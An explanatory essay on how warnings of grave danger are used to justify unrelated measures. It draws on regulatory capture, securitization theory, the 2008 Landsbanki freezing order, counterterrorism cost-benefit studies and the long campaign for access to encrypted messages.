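# How warnings of catastrophe are used to justify unrelated policies

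## What it means for a safety argument to be absorbed

A safety argument is a claim that some danger is grave enough to justify action against it. Scientists, campaigners and officials have made such arguments about terrorism, epidemics, pollution and, more recently, artificial intelligence. A safety argument is absorbed when others use it to justify a measure that does little about the danger, or that serves another aim the people who first made the argument may not share. Several fields have names for parts of this process. In international relations, securitization is the presentation of an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. In privacy law, function creep is the gradual use of a power or database for purposes other than the one that justified it. In economics, regulatory capture is the steering of rules towards the interests of the firms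 they regulate.

Suppose engineers warn that an old dam may burst. They are the originators, the people who first made the argument. A minister who cites their warning in support of a bill is an adopter, a term that also covers agencies and firms. The audience is the legislators and voters whose consent the bill needs. Few of them can inspect the dam, so they trust the engineers about the danger, and they tend to trust the minister about how the bill relates to it. Absorption happens when the minister links the danger to the bill. If the bill bars newcomers from buying land anywhere in the valley, including on hills that no flood could reach, it will do almost nothing about the dam, even if the engineers are entirely right about the danger. One body can be both originator and adopter, as when a government issues the warning and drafts the law.

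Agreement, open compromise and drift can all resemble absorption. A minister who believes the engineers and pays to strengthen the wall agrees with them, even if a cement company profits from the contract. If a farmers' party votes for the repairs only in return for new irrigation channels, that is an open compromise as long as everyone, including the engineers, knows about the deal and nobody presents the channels as flood protection. Drift occurs when a town installs flood sirens and, ten years later, another council uses them to announce a curfew, which nobody had planned when the sirens went in. Drift can leave behind the same sort of power as absorption, but in absorption the second aim existed before the measure passed. That is often hard to establish, because the text of a broad clause doesn't show whether the drafter left it broad on purpose or in a hurry.

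### Who gains from a rule

Much of the thinking about adopters comes from the economics of regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms want to use the state's power to coerce. They prefer rules that keep competitors out to cash subsidies, which attract newcomers who take a share. They often succeed because each firm gains a lot, while each voter loses little and has little reason to study the matter. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which was publicly justified as national defence and cost the country $5 billion or more a year. He observed that if defence had been the goal, a tariff would have been cheaper because the treasury would have kept the proceeds.

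This idea became known as regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. They also think that some of its language exaggerates the power of business, which often fights costly rules and loses, and that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one. A rule can serve both, and the definition of capture that Wei, Ezell and colleagues use in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), a study of capture in AI policy, allows for this by requiring both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that brought it about.

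Stigler's theory doesn't explain why the public puts up with such rules. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). American states used to make bars and liquor stores close on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too, because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers had the money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the two groups disagree on details. Bootleggers would never support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because they would lose their customers.

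Neither theory requires the safety claim to be false. The bootleggers earn the same whether Sunday drinking ruins families or harms nobody. A true warning from respected people is probably more useful to an adopter than a false one, because it holds up when people check it. The two groups need not conspire, or even dislike each other's aims. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to state governance, applies Yandle's theory to AI safety and still grants that many safety advocates are sincere and that such alliances "need not be cynical". So the fact that somebody profits from a rule is no evidence that the danger is unreal, and only weak evidence that the rule is bad.

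### Four questions for judging a case

Few ministers write down that a warning came at a convenient moment, so a judgement about their motives has to rest on dates, legal texts, records of use and public statements. These sources can help establish whether the adopter wanted the measure before anyone raised the danger, whether the measure addresses the danger, how people used it afterwards, and whether those who first gave the warning objected.

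In 1998, members of Congress were attacking a subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for ethanol made from corn. The corn growers' association then marked Earth Day by promoting ethanol as a help against global warming, and according to Yandle's 1999 article, the appeal saved the subsidy. When a measure is older than the argument for it, the danger cannot have been the original reason. The measure may still work, since an agency that has dealt with a hazard for years will have proposals ready, and some of them will be good. If the measure is newer than the argument, the danger still may not be the real reason, because an adopter can have a long-standing aim and no draft bill.

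How well a measure fits the danger is usually the most useful evidence, because anyone can check it without guessing at motives. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, and heavy trucks do damage roads. But Stigler found that Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't change the damage it does to a road, but a truck competes with the railway only if it runs between two stations. Few cases are this clear. Stigler also found that states with longer rail hauls, where trucks threatened the railways less, allowed heavier trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese relay the objection that these states may have had fewer people, and so less to fear from heavy traffic. A poor fit can also result from incompetence or haste, and a measure that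 fits well may still have a second aim.

Records of later use show what a power permits and what officials found it useful for. They are poor evidence of what legislators intended, because a power that was gradually put to new uses can leave the same record as one intended for those uses from the start. An unused power may have no practical effect, or it may act as a deterrent.

An objection from the originators is good evidence that their aims and the adopter's had diverged. Their silence is much weaker evidence that the aims still matched, since they may not have noticed the measure, may depend on the adopter for money or access, or may think the trade-off worthwhile. Objectors also have interests, and Wei and colleagues remark that some companies' accusations of capture seem to serve the accusers.

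### The freezing of Landsbanki's assets

In October 2008 the Icelandic bank Landsbanki, which held deposits from many British savers through its UK branch, Icesave, went into receivership. Iceland's government guaranteed deposits in the bank's Icelandic branches but not those overseas. At 10 a.m. on 8 October the British Treasury made *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008*, which took effect ten minutes later and reached Parliament at noon. It froze the bank's funds in Britain, along with any funds relating to the bank held by Iceland's government, central bank or financial regulator. The Treasury used its powers under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which Parliament had passed in the three months after the attacks of 11 September. The news site Politics.co.uk, which put the assets at about £4 billion, headlined its story *Iceland bank freeze ‘used anti-terror laws’*.

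The headline was accurate, but the wording of the law does not support its suggestion that somebody had stretched a law against terrorists to cover a bank. Under section 4 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, the Treasury may freeze assets if it reasonably believes that a foreign government or resident has taken, or is likely to take, action that threatens the life or property of British nationals or residents, or action "to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy (or part of it)". The House of Lords Select Committee on Merits of Statutory Instruments examined the order and noted in its *Twenty-Ninth Report* (2008) that this part of the Act "contains no explicit reference to terrorism". Any broadening happened at the drafting stage in 2001, when ministers put a general power into an anti-terrorism bill.

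The government already had most of that power before the danger arose. According to the official explanatory notes, *Part 2: Freezing Orders*, section 4 and its neighbours replaced a section of a 1964 emergency law that let the government freeze foreign assets to protect the economy. That law went back to measures from early in the Second World War. The 2001 Act added a threat to life or property as a ground for freezing assets. The terrorist threat helped ministers widen the old power, but when the Treasury froze Landsbanki's funds in 2008, it relied on the part that predated the Act. It could probably have frozen them under the 1964 law if Parliament had rejected the whole Act.

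The freeze did nothing against terrorism, and the Treasury never claimed it did. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* (2008) gives the objective as "To avoid detriment to the UK economy". The order made sense for that purpose. The Treasury regarded the Icelandic guarantee as unlawful discrimination under European rules, and it feared that the bank's assets would leave Britain before anyone knew what British creditors would get. Giving Parliament the usual 21 days' notice would have allowed time for the assets to leave. The order still needed approval from both Houses within 28 days to stay in force, and they approved it.

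The freezing power was poorly suited to terrorism from the start. Two years after the Act passed, it was reviewed by the Privy Counsellor Review Committee, a group of senior parliamentarians under Lord Newton. In its *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Review* (2003), the committee thought the Treasury was unlikely to use the power against terrorists because it had a better tool, a separate order implementing a United Nations resolution. That order defined terrorism narrowly, covered British nationals as well as foreigners, and let those affected appeal to the High Court.

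The Treasury had not used the power by December 2003. The Landsbanki order lasted until June 2009, when Landsbanki's resolution committee (2009) welcomed its removal. In January 2016 the Treasury used the other ground, the threat to life, to freeze the assets of the two Russians whom a British public inquiry had just held responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko in London. Freezing orders lapse after two years, so it replaced that one with *The Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun Freezing Order 2018*. These few uses hardly amount to a pattern of abuse. In the week of the Landsbanki order, the Treasury dealt with the British subsidiaries of Icelandic banks under a different law, the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008, a temporary measure that Parliament had rushed through that February to nationalise the bank Northern Rock. The Treasury seems to have chosen whichever law fitted each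 bank.

The question about objections is hard to answer here because the government both originated the argument and adopted it. The Newton committee comes closest to an independent originator. It accepted that the threat was serious and that Britain needed special laws to meet it, but it wanted those laws confined to terrorism. It recommended that Parliament reconsider the general freezing power in a law on civil emergencies and then let the 2001 version lapse, partly because the Act provided no appeal against an order. Ministers rejected most of the committee's recommendations. When a peer asked why they had done so before Parliament debated the recommendations, the reply in Hansard (2004) was that the report had received "careful consideration". Liberty and JUSTICE, two human rights organisations, were still complaining about the neglected advice in their briefing on a 2010 asset-freezing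 bill. These responses show unease about the breadth of the power, but they don't show that the committee would have opposed freezing a failed bank's assets.

The Landsbanki case is a famous but weak example of absorption. Some absorption occurred in 2001, when Parliament passed a general power as part of an emergency bill in under five weeks, but there was little or none in 2008, when the Treasury gave an economic reason for an economic measure.

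Another part of the same Act is a much stronger example. In June 2000 a government policy unit recommended that the Inland Revenue, the tax authority, should be free to pass information to criminal investigators. In January 2001 ministers extended the idea to public bodies in general and put it into a criminal justice bill, but they dropped it after opposition in the House of Lords. After 11 September they put it into the anti-terrorism bill, still covering every kind of crime, and it passed. Between January 2002 and September 2003 the Inland Revenue made 19,909 disclosures under the Act, of which 701, or 4 per cent, concerned terrorism. At the customs service the share was 21 per cent, so the power was of some use against terrorism. Many of the other disclosures helped a national investigation into indecent images of children, which few people would have wanted to hinder, and the Newton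 committee thought that the Inland Revenue had behaved responsibly. The committee objected to passing ordinary criminal law by emergency procedure, which it wrote "undermines the consensus for the use of such procedures in justifiable cases".

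## How a claim of extreme danger loosens ordinary limits

Before legislators pass a bill, they usually ask what it will cost, whom it will hurt and whether a milder measure would work. If a minister tells them that a dam is about to burst, they ask fewer of these questions. In *Security* (1998), the founding text of securitization theory, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain how this happens.

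Wæver began developing the idea as the Cold War ended, when many scholars wanted to treat poverty, migration and pollution as security problems. He was wary because the word "security" suggests an enemy and defence by the state. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), he compared using the word to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. An official who calls a development a security problem "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". The claim has force because it appeals to survival. If the state falls, its tax rates and planning rules no longer matter, so whatever might bring it down has to come first, and objections about cost or procedure seem beside the point.

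### From a warning to an exceptional measure

The process starts when someone declares that a thing with a claim to survive is in mortal danger. Securitization theorists call the speaker the securitizing actor and the endangered thing the referent object. The referent object is often the state, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that it can also be an industry, a religious community or a single species. The actor then asks for an emergency measure that ordinary rules would forbid or delay, such as secrecy, the use of force or the suspension of a civil right. Theorists call the declaration and request together a securitizing move. The issue becomes securitized if an audience accepts the move, but audiences sometimes refuse.

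Ministers and officials make most securitizing moves, but *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, notes that lobbyists and pressure groups can do so too. So both the originators of a warning and its adopters can be securitizing actors. Engineers make a securitizing move if they tell the government that the valley will flood unless it empties the reservoir tonight, whatever the law on water rights. The minister makes another by citing the engineers and asking for emergency powers over land sales.

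Different measures need the agreement of different audiences. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), a review of the research, distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in the legislature. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead.

An audience that accepts a securitizing move accepts both that the danger is mortal and that the proposed measure is necessary. The speaker may have excellent evidence of the danger but none that the measure is necessary. Once people agree about the danger, policy makers gain wide discretion over how to respond, and they can use it to pursue an aim they already had. Wæver recognized this early, writing that those in power "can always try to use the instrument of securitization" to gain control over an issue. For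 this reason, he and his colleagues generally preferred desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining.

A second group of scholars, often called the Paris School, thinks the Copenhagen account depends too much on speeches. Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and others study what police officers, border guards and intelligence officers do every day. When these officials handle migration, asylum, drug trafficking and terrorism in the same offices and with the same tools, they come to treat all four as one field of danger, which Bigo calls a security continuum. Nobody has to announce that asylum seekers threaten the nation's survival. Balzacq found a similar effect in the European Union's information systems, where links between databases drew more officials into security work. Basaran showed that governments used ordinary laws to create airport waiting zones, where they hold people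 outside the usual protections.

An observer who looks for cases of absorption only in emergency sessions and dramatic speeches will notice the British anti-terrorism act of 2001 but could miss an administrative form, a data-sharing agreement or a change in who attends which meetings. The Paris School's broader view, however, makes it harder to say when securitization has taken place if no speech, vote or broken rule marks the moment.

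### Threat language and risk language

Some descriptions of the same danger invite exceptional measures more than others. Scholars of climate policy distinguish threat language from risk language, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply the distinction to AI in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. A speaker using threat language describes urgent, direct harm to something precious, usually by an enemy who intends it, and asks for defence and exceptional measures. A speaker using risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions, safety margins and regulation. Both differ from normal politics, in which people trade one good off against another.

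A minister using threat language about the dam might talk of saboteurs from the next valley and ask for armed guards, secret plans and powers to search travellers. In risk language, the minister would talk about old concrete, heavy rain and missed inspections, and ask for a wider spillway and a yearly survey. In normal politics, the minister would debate whether to spend the money on the dam or on a hospital. The minister could be right about the probability of a flood in all three cases.

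Threat language is more useful than risk language for justifying an unrelated policy, because it identifies a group of people, and measures against that group then look like measures against the danger. Risk language is usually easier to check, because it cites a cause and people can ask whether the measure acts on it. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that risk language can spread a vague and lasting sense of insecurity and encourage people to monitor their own behavior. Measures against a risk can also continue indefinitely, as with inspections of old concrete, whereas a campaign against saboteurs may end when the police catch them.

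### Twenty-five American texts about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the language Americans use about AI in 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They labelled passages by theme, using thirty codes. They took the first codes from securitization theory and added the rest after an initial reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

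"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. Part of that gap arises because "risk" is about three times as common as "threat", but the pattern remains after adjusting for how often each code was used. "Regulation" accompanied almost 6 per cent of the uses of "risk", under 2 per cent of those of "threat" and 0.4 per cent of those of "adversary". The order reverses for "militarization", which accompanied about 2 per cent of the uses of "risk", 3 per cent of those of "threat" and 7 per cent of those of "adversary".

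The contrast is sharpest between two government documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32 per cent of all codings and "militarization" 1.60 per cent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34 per cent and "militarization" 10.67 per cent. That report also contained 696 references to China. Two of the 25 texts used neither threat nor risk language. One was a 2024 State Department statement, which mentioned no enemy and nothing in need of protection.

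Most of the technical organisations described a danger to humanity, while government bodies usually described a danger to the nation. The technical organisations differed in their language, however. The researchers classed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement (2023), which put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, as threat language. They classed the longer statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as risk language, because the scientists warned of catastrophe but asked for research and a prudent system of international governance.

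Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that an institution's mandate shapes its language, with defence and security bodies tending to speak of threats and civilian departments of risks. They suspect that the party in power matters too, since most of the threat texts date from President Trump's first term. However, they call the evidence inconclusive, and one of Trump's orders from 2020 was closer to risk language. They recommend that governments treat AI as a risk and gradually bring it into ordinary policymaking. They argue that many proposals don't require an emergency. Biden's order required developers of very large models to report on their training and test results, and drug makers and airlines have long had similar duties. But a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

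The study is a useful description of 25 texts but weak evidence about anything larger. The researchers chose government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so "security" predictably came first, and the counts can't show how common security language is in American discussion of AI. A commission on national security will write about armies and rivals whatever its authors think of AI. Long reports also dominate the pooled counts, while the best-known warning in the collection is one sentence long. Most importantly for securitization theory, the study covers only speakers, so it can't show which texts persuaded audiences to accept an exceptional measure. The researchers didn't compare the results of policies, so their preference for risk language rests on earlier scholarship and their own reasoning. Both researchers work for the Observatory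 of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the research.

### The risk and the cut in the risk

Whatever language the speaker uses, the audience needs to know how much the proposed measure would change. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss *L*, and a measure has a full cost *C*, including what it costs people in money, time and liberty. If the measure lowers the probability of the disaster by Δ*p*, it is worth having when

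Δ*p* × *L* > *C*.

Speakers often defend a measure by citing *p*, the whole probability of the disaster, when the measure's value depends on Δ*p*, the amount by which it changes that probability. If a dam has a 2 per cent chance of bursting in the next ten years and a burst would cost £1 billion, the expected loss is £20 million. The government is considering two measures that cost £5 million each. New drains would relieve the pressure on the wall and lower the probability to 0.5 per cent, which would cut the expected loss by £15 million, three times what the drains cost. A ban on land sales would leave the probability at 2 per cent, so it would be worth nothing as protection against the flood. Yet the minister can truthfully say in defence of either measure that the valley faces a 2 per cent chance of losing £1 billion and that the bill costs only £5 million.

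The expected loss, *p* × *L*, is the most any measure can be worth, because no measure can remove more than the whole risk. A bill costing £30 million would fail this test even if it made the dam perfectly safe. But a cost below the limit is very weak evidence that a bill is worthwhile, and the limit rises with the size of the disaster. If the loss were £1 trillion, the expected loss would be £20 billion, and almost any bill would look cheap by comparison.

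A very large loss also weakens the correct test. With £1 trillion at stake, a measure costing £5 million breaks even if it lowers the probability by just five in a million. No engineer could detect so small a change, so critics can't refute an adopter who claims it. The argument has some merit, because tiny cuts in the chance of an enormous loss are valuable. The better reply is to compare measures. When two measures address the same disaster, the loss, *L*, is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. The drains lower the probability by 15,000 in a million for the same £5 million, which is 3,000 times as much as the other measure needs to break even. The money should therefore go to the drains first, however terrible the flood would be.

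### What homeland security would have to prevent

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart examined whether the increase in American domestic security spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was justified by its benefits. By their estimate, government agencies were spending about $75 billion a year more by 2009 than before the attacks. They calculated the benefit by multiplying the probability of a successful attack by the loss it would cause and by the share of the risk that the spending removes. Since nobody knew the probability, they worked backwards to find how many attacks a year would be needed for the spending to break even.

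They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public removed half the risk and that the new spending removed another 45 per cent, which they considered generous. If a car bomb in Times Square would cause a loss of $100 million, the break-even point is $75 billion divided by 45 per cent of $100 million, or 1,667 attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, repeated the calculation with somewhat different assumptions, crediting the new spending with removing half the risk.

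| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks a year to break even, 2011 assumptions | Attacks a year to break even, 2014 assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car bomb in Times Square | $100 million (2011); $500 million (2014) | 1,667 | 300 |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 | 30 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central station | $5 trillion | 0.033 | 0.03 |

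The figure fell from 1,667 to 300 mainly because Mueller and Stewart raised the assumed loss fivefold, after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 showed how much a manhunt and closed businesses can cost a city. The figure is therefore sensitive to the assumed loss, but the conclusion about small attacks is more reliable because even 300 a year is far more than have ever occurred. Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks within the United States in the twelve years after 2001, with 19 people killed.

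Mueller and Stewart found that some counterterrorism spending could be justified. If the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget removes 90 per cent of the risk, it pays for itself by preventing one attack on the scale of 11 September every 60 years. Hardened cockpit doors also seemed worth their cost, while air marshals and full-body scanners did not. The Department of Homeland Security seldom drew such distinctions. Mueller and Stewart describe a scoring system in which officials gave a possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one. Because officials added the two scores, a target that nobody would ever attack could still score 80 out of 100.

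One could reasonably object that the spending may have prevented further attacks, or that officials may have stopped plots they can't disclose. Mueller and Stewart reply that there were also few plots in the first months after the attacks, before most of the new measures were in place, and that agencies usually publicize their successes. A *Washington Post* reporter who kept hearing of secret successes asked for descriptions, even general ones, and received none. This makes a large number of undisclosed foiled plots unlikely, though outsiders can't rule it out.

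Some people think a death from terrorism should count for more than a death on the road because it spreads fear, and a study for the department proposed counting it double. Doubling every loss in the table would only halve the number of attacks needed, to 150 car bombs a year. The possibility of war is a more serious difficulty. The attacks of 2001 led to wars that cost trillions, and a measure that prevented the next such war would justify almost any expense. Mueller and Stewart answer that the United States paid for both the wars and the security. That is true of the 2001 attacks, but it doesn't show what a second attack would have led to.

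The main disagreement is over how likely a nuclear attack is. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney, told that al-Qaeda probably had no nuclear weapon, answered that even a 1 per cent chance had to be treated as a certainty. Mueller and Stewart calculate that the whole increase in security spending would break even if there were a yearly chance of about 3.3 per cent, or about once in thirty years, that the group both had a bomb and could set it off in a crowded city such as New York. They add that somebody who fears a nuclear bomb should pay for measures against nuclear bombs rather than for guarding ordinary buildings. Even a high chance of nuclear attack would not justify spending that does nothing to reduce the danger.

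Opinio Juris' *Counter-terrorism and the Limits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2009) presented Mueller's approach as advice to get used to terrorism. That is a little unfair, since Mueller would spend money on cockpit doors, but it identifies a real limit. His method depends on past frequencies, so it is least useful when people fear something that has never happened. Mueller and Stewart place the burden of proof on those who predict a break with the past. That is reasonable for terrorism, which has decades of records, but there may be no such record for a new technology or pathogen.

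### Real and constructed emergencies

Critics of securitization theory complain that nobody can use it to tell a real emergency from an invented one. In 2002 and 2003 President Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction, and he was wrong. If he had been right, the theorists would have described the same actor, audience and exceptional measure. Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". This is defensible as a description of how governments behave, and it lets researchers study the politics of a warning without first settling the science. But it is useless for deciding whether to support a measure, and the general preference for desecuritization makes matters worse if the danger is real.

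The theory has problems even as a description. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that Buzan and his colleagues required the audience to accept the move but gave only vague signs of what counts as acceptance. Researchers have also mostly studied moves that succeeded, so they know less about why audiences refuse. Lene Hansen, who works in the same tradition, argued that the people in most danger may be unable to speak about it. A woman at risk of an honour killing may put herself in greater danger by asking for protection. Her situation would not count as a security problem if such problems exist only once somebody powerful announces them.

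Some critics want more securitization. Critical Legal Thinking cites the argument that climate change is so grave that governments should treat it as a matter of survival, because nothing less will free up the necessary resources. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who prefer ordinary policymaking, accept that treating AI as a matter of national security may allow quick, effective action in certain settings.

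The case for exceptional measures is strongest when ordinary procedure would take so long that the measure could no longer work. If engineers find a crack in a dam that may open within two days, an order to leave the valley tonight could save nearly everyone. A public hearing would normally improve such an order, but here it would delay the evacuation until it was too late to save anyone. The British Treasury faced a milder version of this problem with Landsbanki in 2008. The case is stronger when the losses would be irreversible, since a government can apologise and pay compensation for an unnecessary evacuation, but it can't bring back people who have drowned.

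Officials who skip the hearing don't hear objections that might have shown them their mistake. That risk is worth taking for the evacuation, because people would die if it were delayed, but rushing the ban on land sales gains nothing, since the ban would protect the valley just as well after a year of debate.

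## Encryption: one proposal, a succession of dangers

A minister who loses the debate on land sales can keep the bill and reintroduce it after the next flood, wildfire or run of burglaries. The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US government. He found that officials, lobbyists and experts often work on a favourite proposal for years while they wait for a problem to attach it to. Supporters of federal money for buses and trains first presented it as a remedy for traffic jams, then for air pollution when people began to worry about the environment, and then for dependence on oil when fuel ran short.

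According to Kingdon, a proposal has its best chance when people are paying attention to a problem, someone has a worked-out answer ready and the political mood is favourable. He called such a moment a policy window. A disaster or an election can open one, but it soon closes, so people who already have a draft have a large advantage over those who must start writing. When supporters give a succession of reasons for a measure, it may simply have many benefits, as buses reduce traffic, pollution and oil use, but the supporters may also want it for a reason they don't give.

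For more than thirty years, police and intelligence agencies in the United States and Europe have asked for a way to read encrypted messages. In that time they have cited drug dealers, terrorists, kidnappers and people who abuse children as the main reasons.

### Spare keys and searches on the phone

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. With ordinary webmail, the company holds a key, so it can read the mail and hand it to police who bring a warrant. With end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, only the sender's and recipient's phones hold the keys. The company carries the message but can't read it, so it can't give police a readable copy even if they bring a warrant.

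Governments have mostly proposed two ways around this. Under key escrow, a third party keeps a spare copy of every key and gives it to the police when a judge approves. Under client-side scanning, software on the phone inspects each message before encryption or after decryption. To find known images, the software reduces every picture to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures that investigators have confirmed as illegal. This method can't detect new images or grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. For these the software has to use a classifier, a model trained on examples to estimate how likely a picture or conversation is to be illegal.

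Escrow leaves everyone's messages unread until an officer names a suspect. Client-side scanning inspects the messages of everyone who uses the app, though it reports only what it flags. The measure demanded has therefore changed somewhat, but the aim has remained to give the state some way into messages that only their users can read.

### From the Clipper chip to "going dark"

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed for encrypted telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Police with legal authority to tap a call would collect both halves. The White House said that terrorists, drug dealers and other criminals could exploit encryption. Manufacturers were free to ignore the chip, but the government hoped that its own purchases would make it the standard.

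In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could keep the strong encryption while avoiding the escrow. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that identified the key police would need, and only a 16-bit checksum protected that block from forgery. A user needed about 65,000 guesses to find a false block that the other phone would accept. Few people bought the phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

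The demand returned after September 2014, when Apple announced that it could no longer unlock iPhones running its new software. James Comey, the director of the FBI, said that investigators were "going dark". In July 2015 he and Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, made their case at the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Going Dark* (2015). Yates complained that messages had become "warrant-proof". Her examples were a child pornographer's photographs, a gang member's texts, a kidnapper talking to accomplices, and members of ISIL (Islamic State) planning an attack. She focused on ISIL, which was approaching Americans on Twitter and then moving the conversation to encrypted apps.

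Yates had a reason to list such different crimes together. Encryption that blocks a warrant in one kind of case blocks it in the others too, so an official who talks about terrorism this year and kidnapping the next is not necessarily inventing anything. But a measure with so many uses can always be justified by whichever crime people fear most at the time, so the crime officials cite is a poor guide to why they want the measure or how they would use it.

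Congress was not persuaded. In August 2015 Robert Litt, the top lawyer in the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, wrote to colleagues that the mood "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack or criminal event" in which encryption could be shown to have hindered the police. He recommended "keeping our options open for such a situation". According to *The Intercept*, the *Washington Post* obtained the email, along with a complaint from an unnamed senior official that the government lacked "the perfect example", such as a dead child or a terrorist act. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted that the bureau had "done a really bad job collecting empirical data" on the problem.

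Litt's email is unusually direct evidence that an official was waiting for a policy window. He didn't hope for an attack, and he was waiting for proof that encryption had caused harm as well as for a change of mood. But one terrible case can change the mood while proving only that encryption once hindered an investigation. It doesn't establish how often that happens, or what would follow if every phone had a built-in way around its encryption.

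### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 a married couple who supported Islamic State killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Police killed both and recovered an iPhone the husband used for his county job. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode without limit and without the phone erasing itself. Apple refused, arguing that the same software would work on other phones and that police would soon ask it to unlock more of them.

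The government could hardly have found a better case, since the crime was terrorism, the suspect was dead, and the county, which owned the phone, consented to the search. Comey told Congress that the FBI could not open the phone without Apple. On 21 March, the day before the court hearing, the Justice Department announced that an outside party had offered a way to open the phone. A week later the FBI had got in, and the department dropped the case.

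The Justice Department's inspector general investigated after Hess raised concerns, and reported in March 2018 that Comey had not lied, since the FBI had no method of opening the phone when he testified. But the FBI's technical units had not properly asked one another for help. The head of one unit knew a contractor who was about 90 per cent of the way to a solution, but began asking contractors only shortly before the department went to court. The head of another unit was unhappy when the contractor succeeded, because that ended the case against Apple. He seems to have cared more about getting a court ruling than about opening the phone, and Hess had come to suspect that he had kept quiet about other methods in order to get one. The inspector general blamed poor communication and did not establish that anyone had hidden a method.

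The FBI's statistics were no better than its example. Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, said repeatedly that the bureau had failed to open about 7,800 devices in the 2017 fiscal year. In May 2018 the FBI admitted to the *Washington Post* that it had counted many devices more than once, because it had added up entries from three databases. The newspaper put the true number at between 1,000 and 2,000, so the FBI had overstated it by a factor of roughly four to eight. The bureau blamed a programming error, and nothing suggests that it lied, but it had used the figure for months as its main evidence for a change in the law, apparently without checking it. Even with the correct number, legislators would not know how many of the investigations involving those devices failed.

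### The European law against child abuse images

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation, which opponents call Chat Control, to prevent and combat child sexual abuse. European privacy law normally forbids companies to search private messages. Since 2021 a temporary exception had let them search voluntarily for abuse material, but the Commission thought this system was failing as the material spread. Under the proposal, companies would have to detect, report, remove and block abuse material, and a new EU Centre would supply them with the fingerprints of confirmed images (Pingen 2025, *CSAM Regulation*).

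The disputed part was the detection order, with which an authority could require a company to search its service for known images, new images or grooming. The text made no exception for end-to-end encryption, so a company that could not read its users' messages could have complied only by scanning on their phones. Critics warned of blanket surveillance, because an order would cover many people who were not suspected of anything. The proposal went further in this respect than the Clipper chip scheme, under which police needed a suspect before they could listen.

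Europol, the EU's police agency, soon asked for more than the draft offered. Under the draft, the EU Centre would filter companies' reports and pass on to the police those that were not manifestly unfounded. According to minutes quoted in Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data*, Europol said in a 2022 meeting with a senior Commission official that "All data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement". It also wanted good data to train its algorithms, and proposed using the scanning technology to look for material other than child abuse. Techzine's *Europol sought unlimited access to data from chat services* adds that the agency wanted no limits on how it used the data, and an exemption for police in the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

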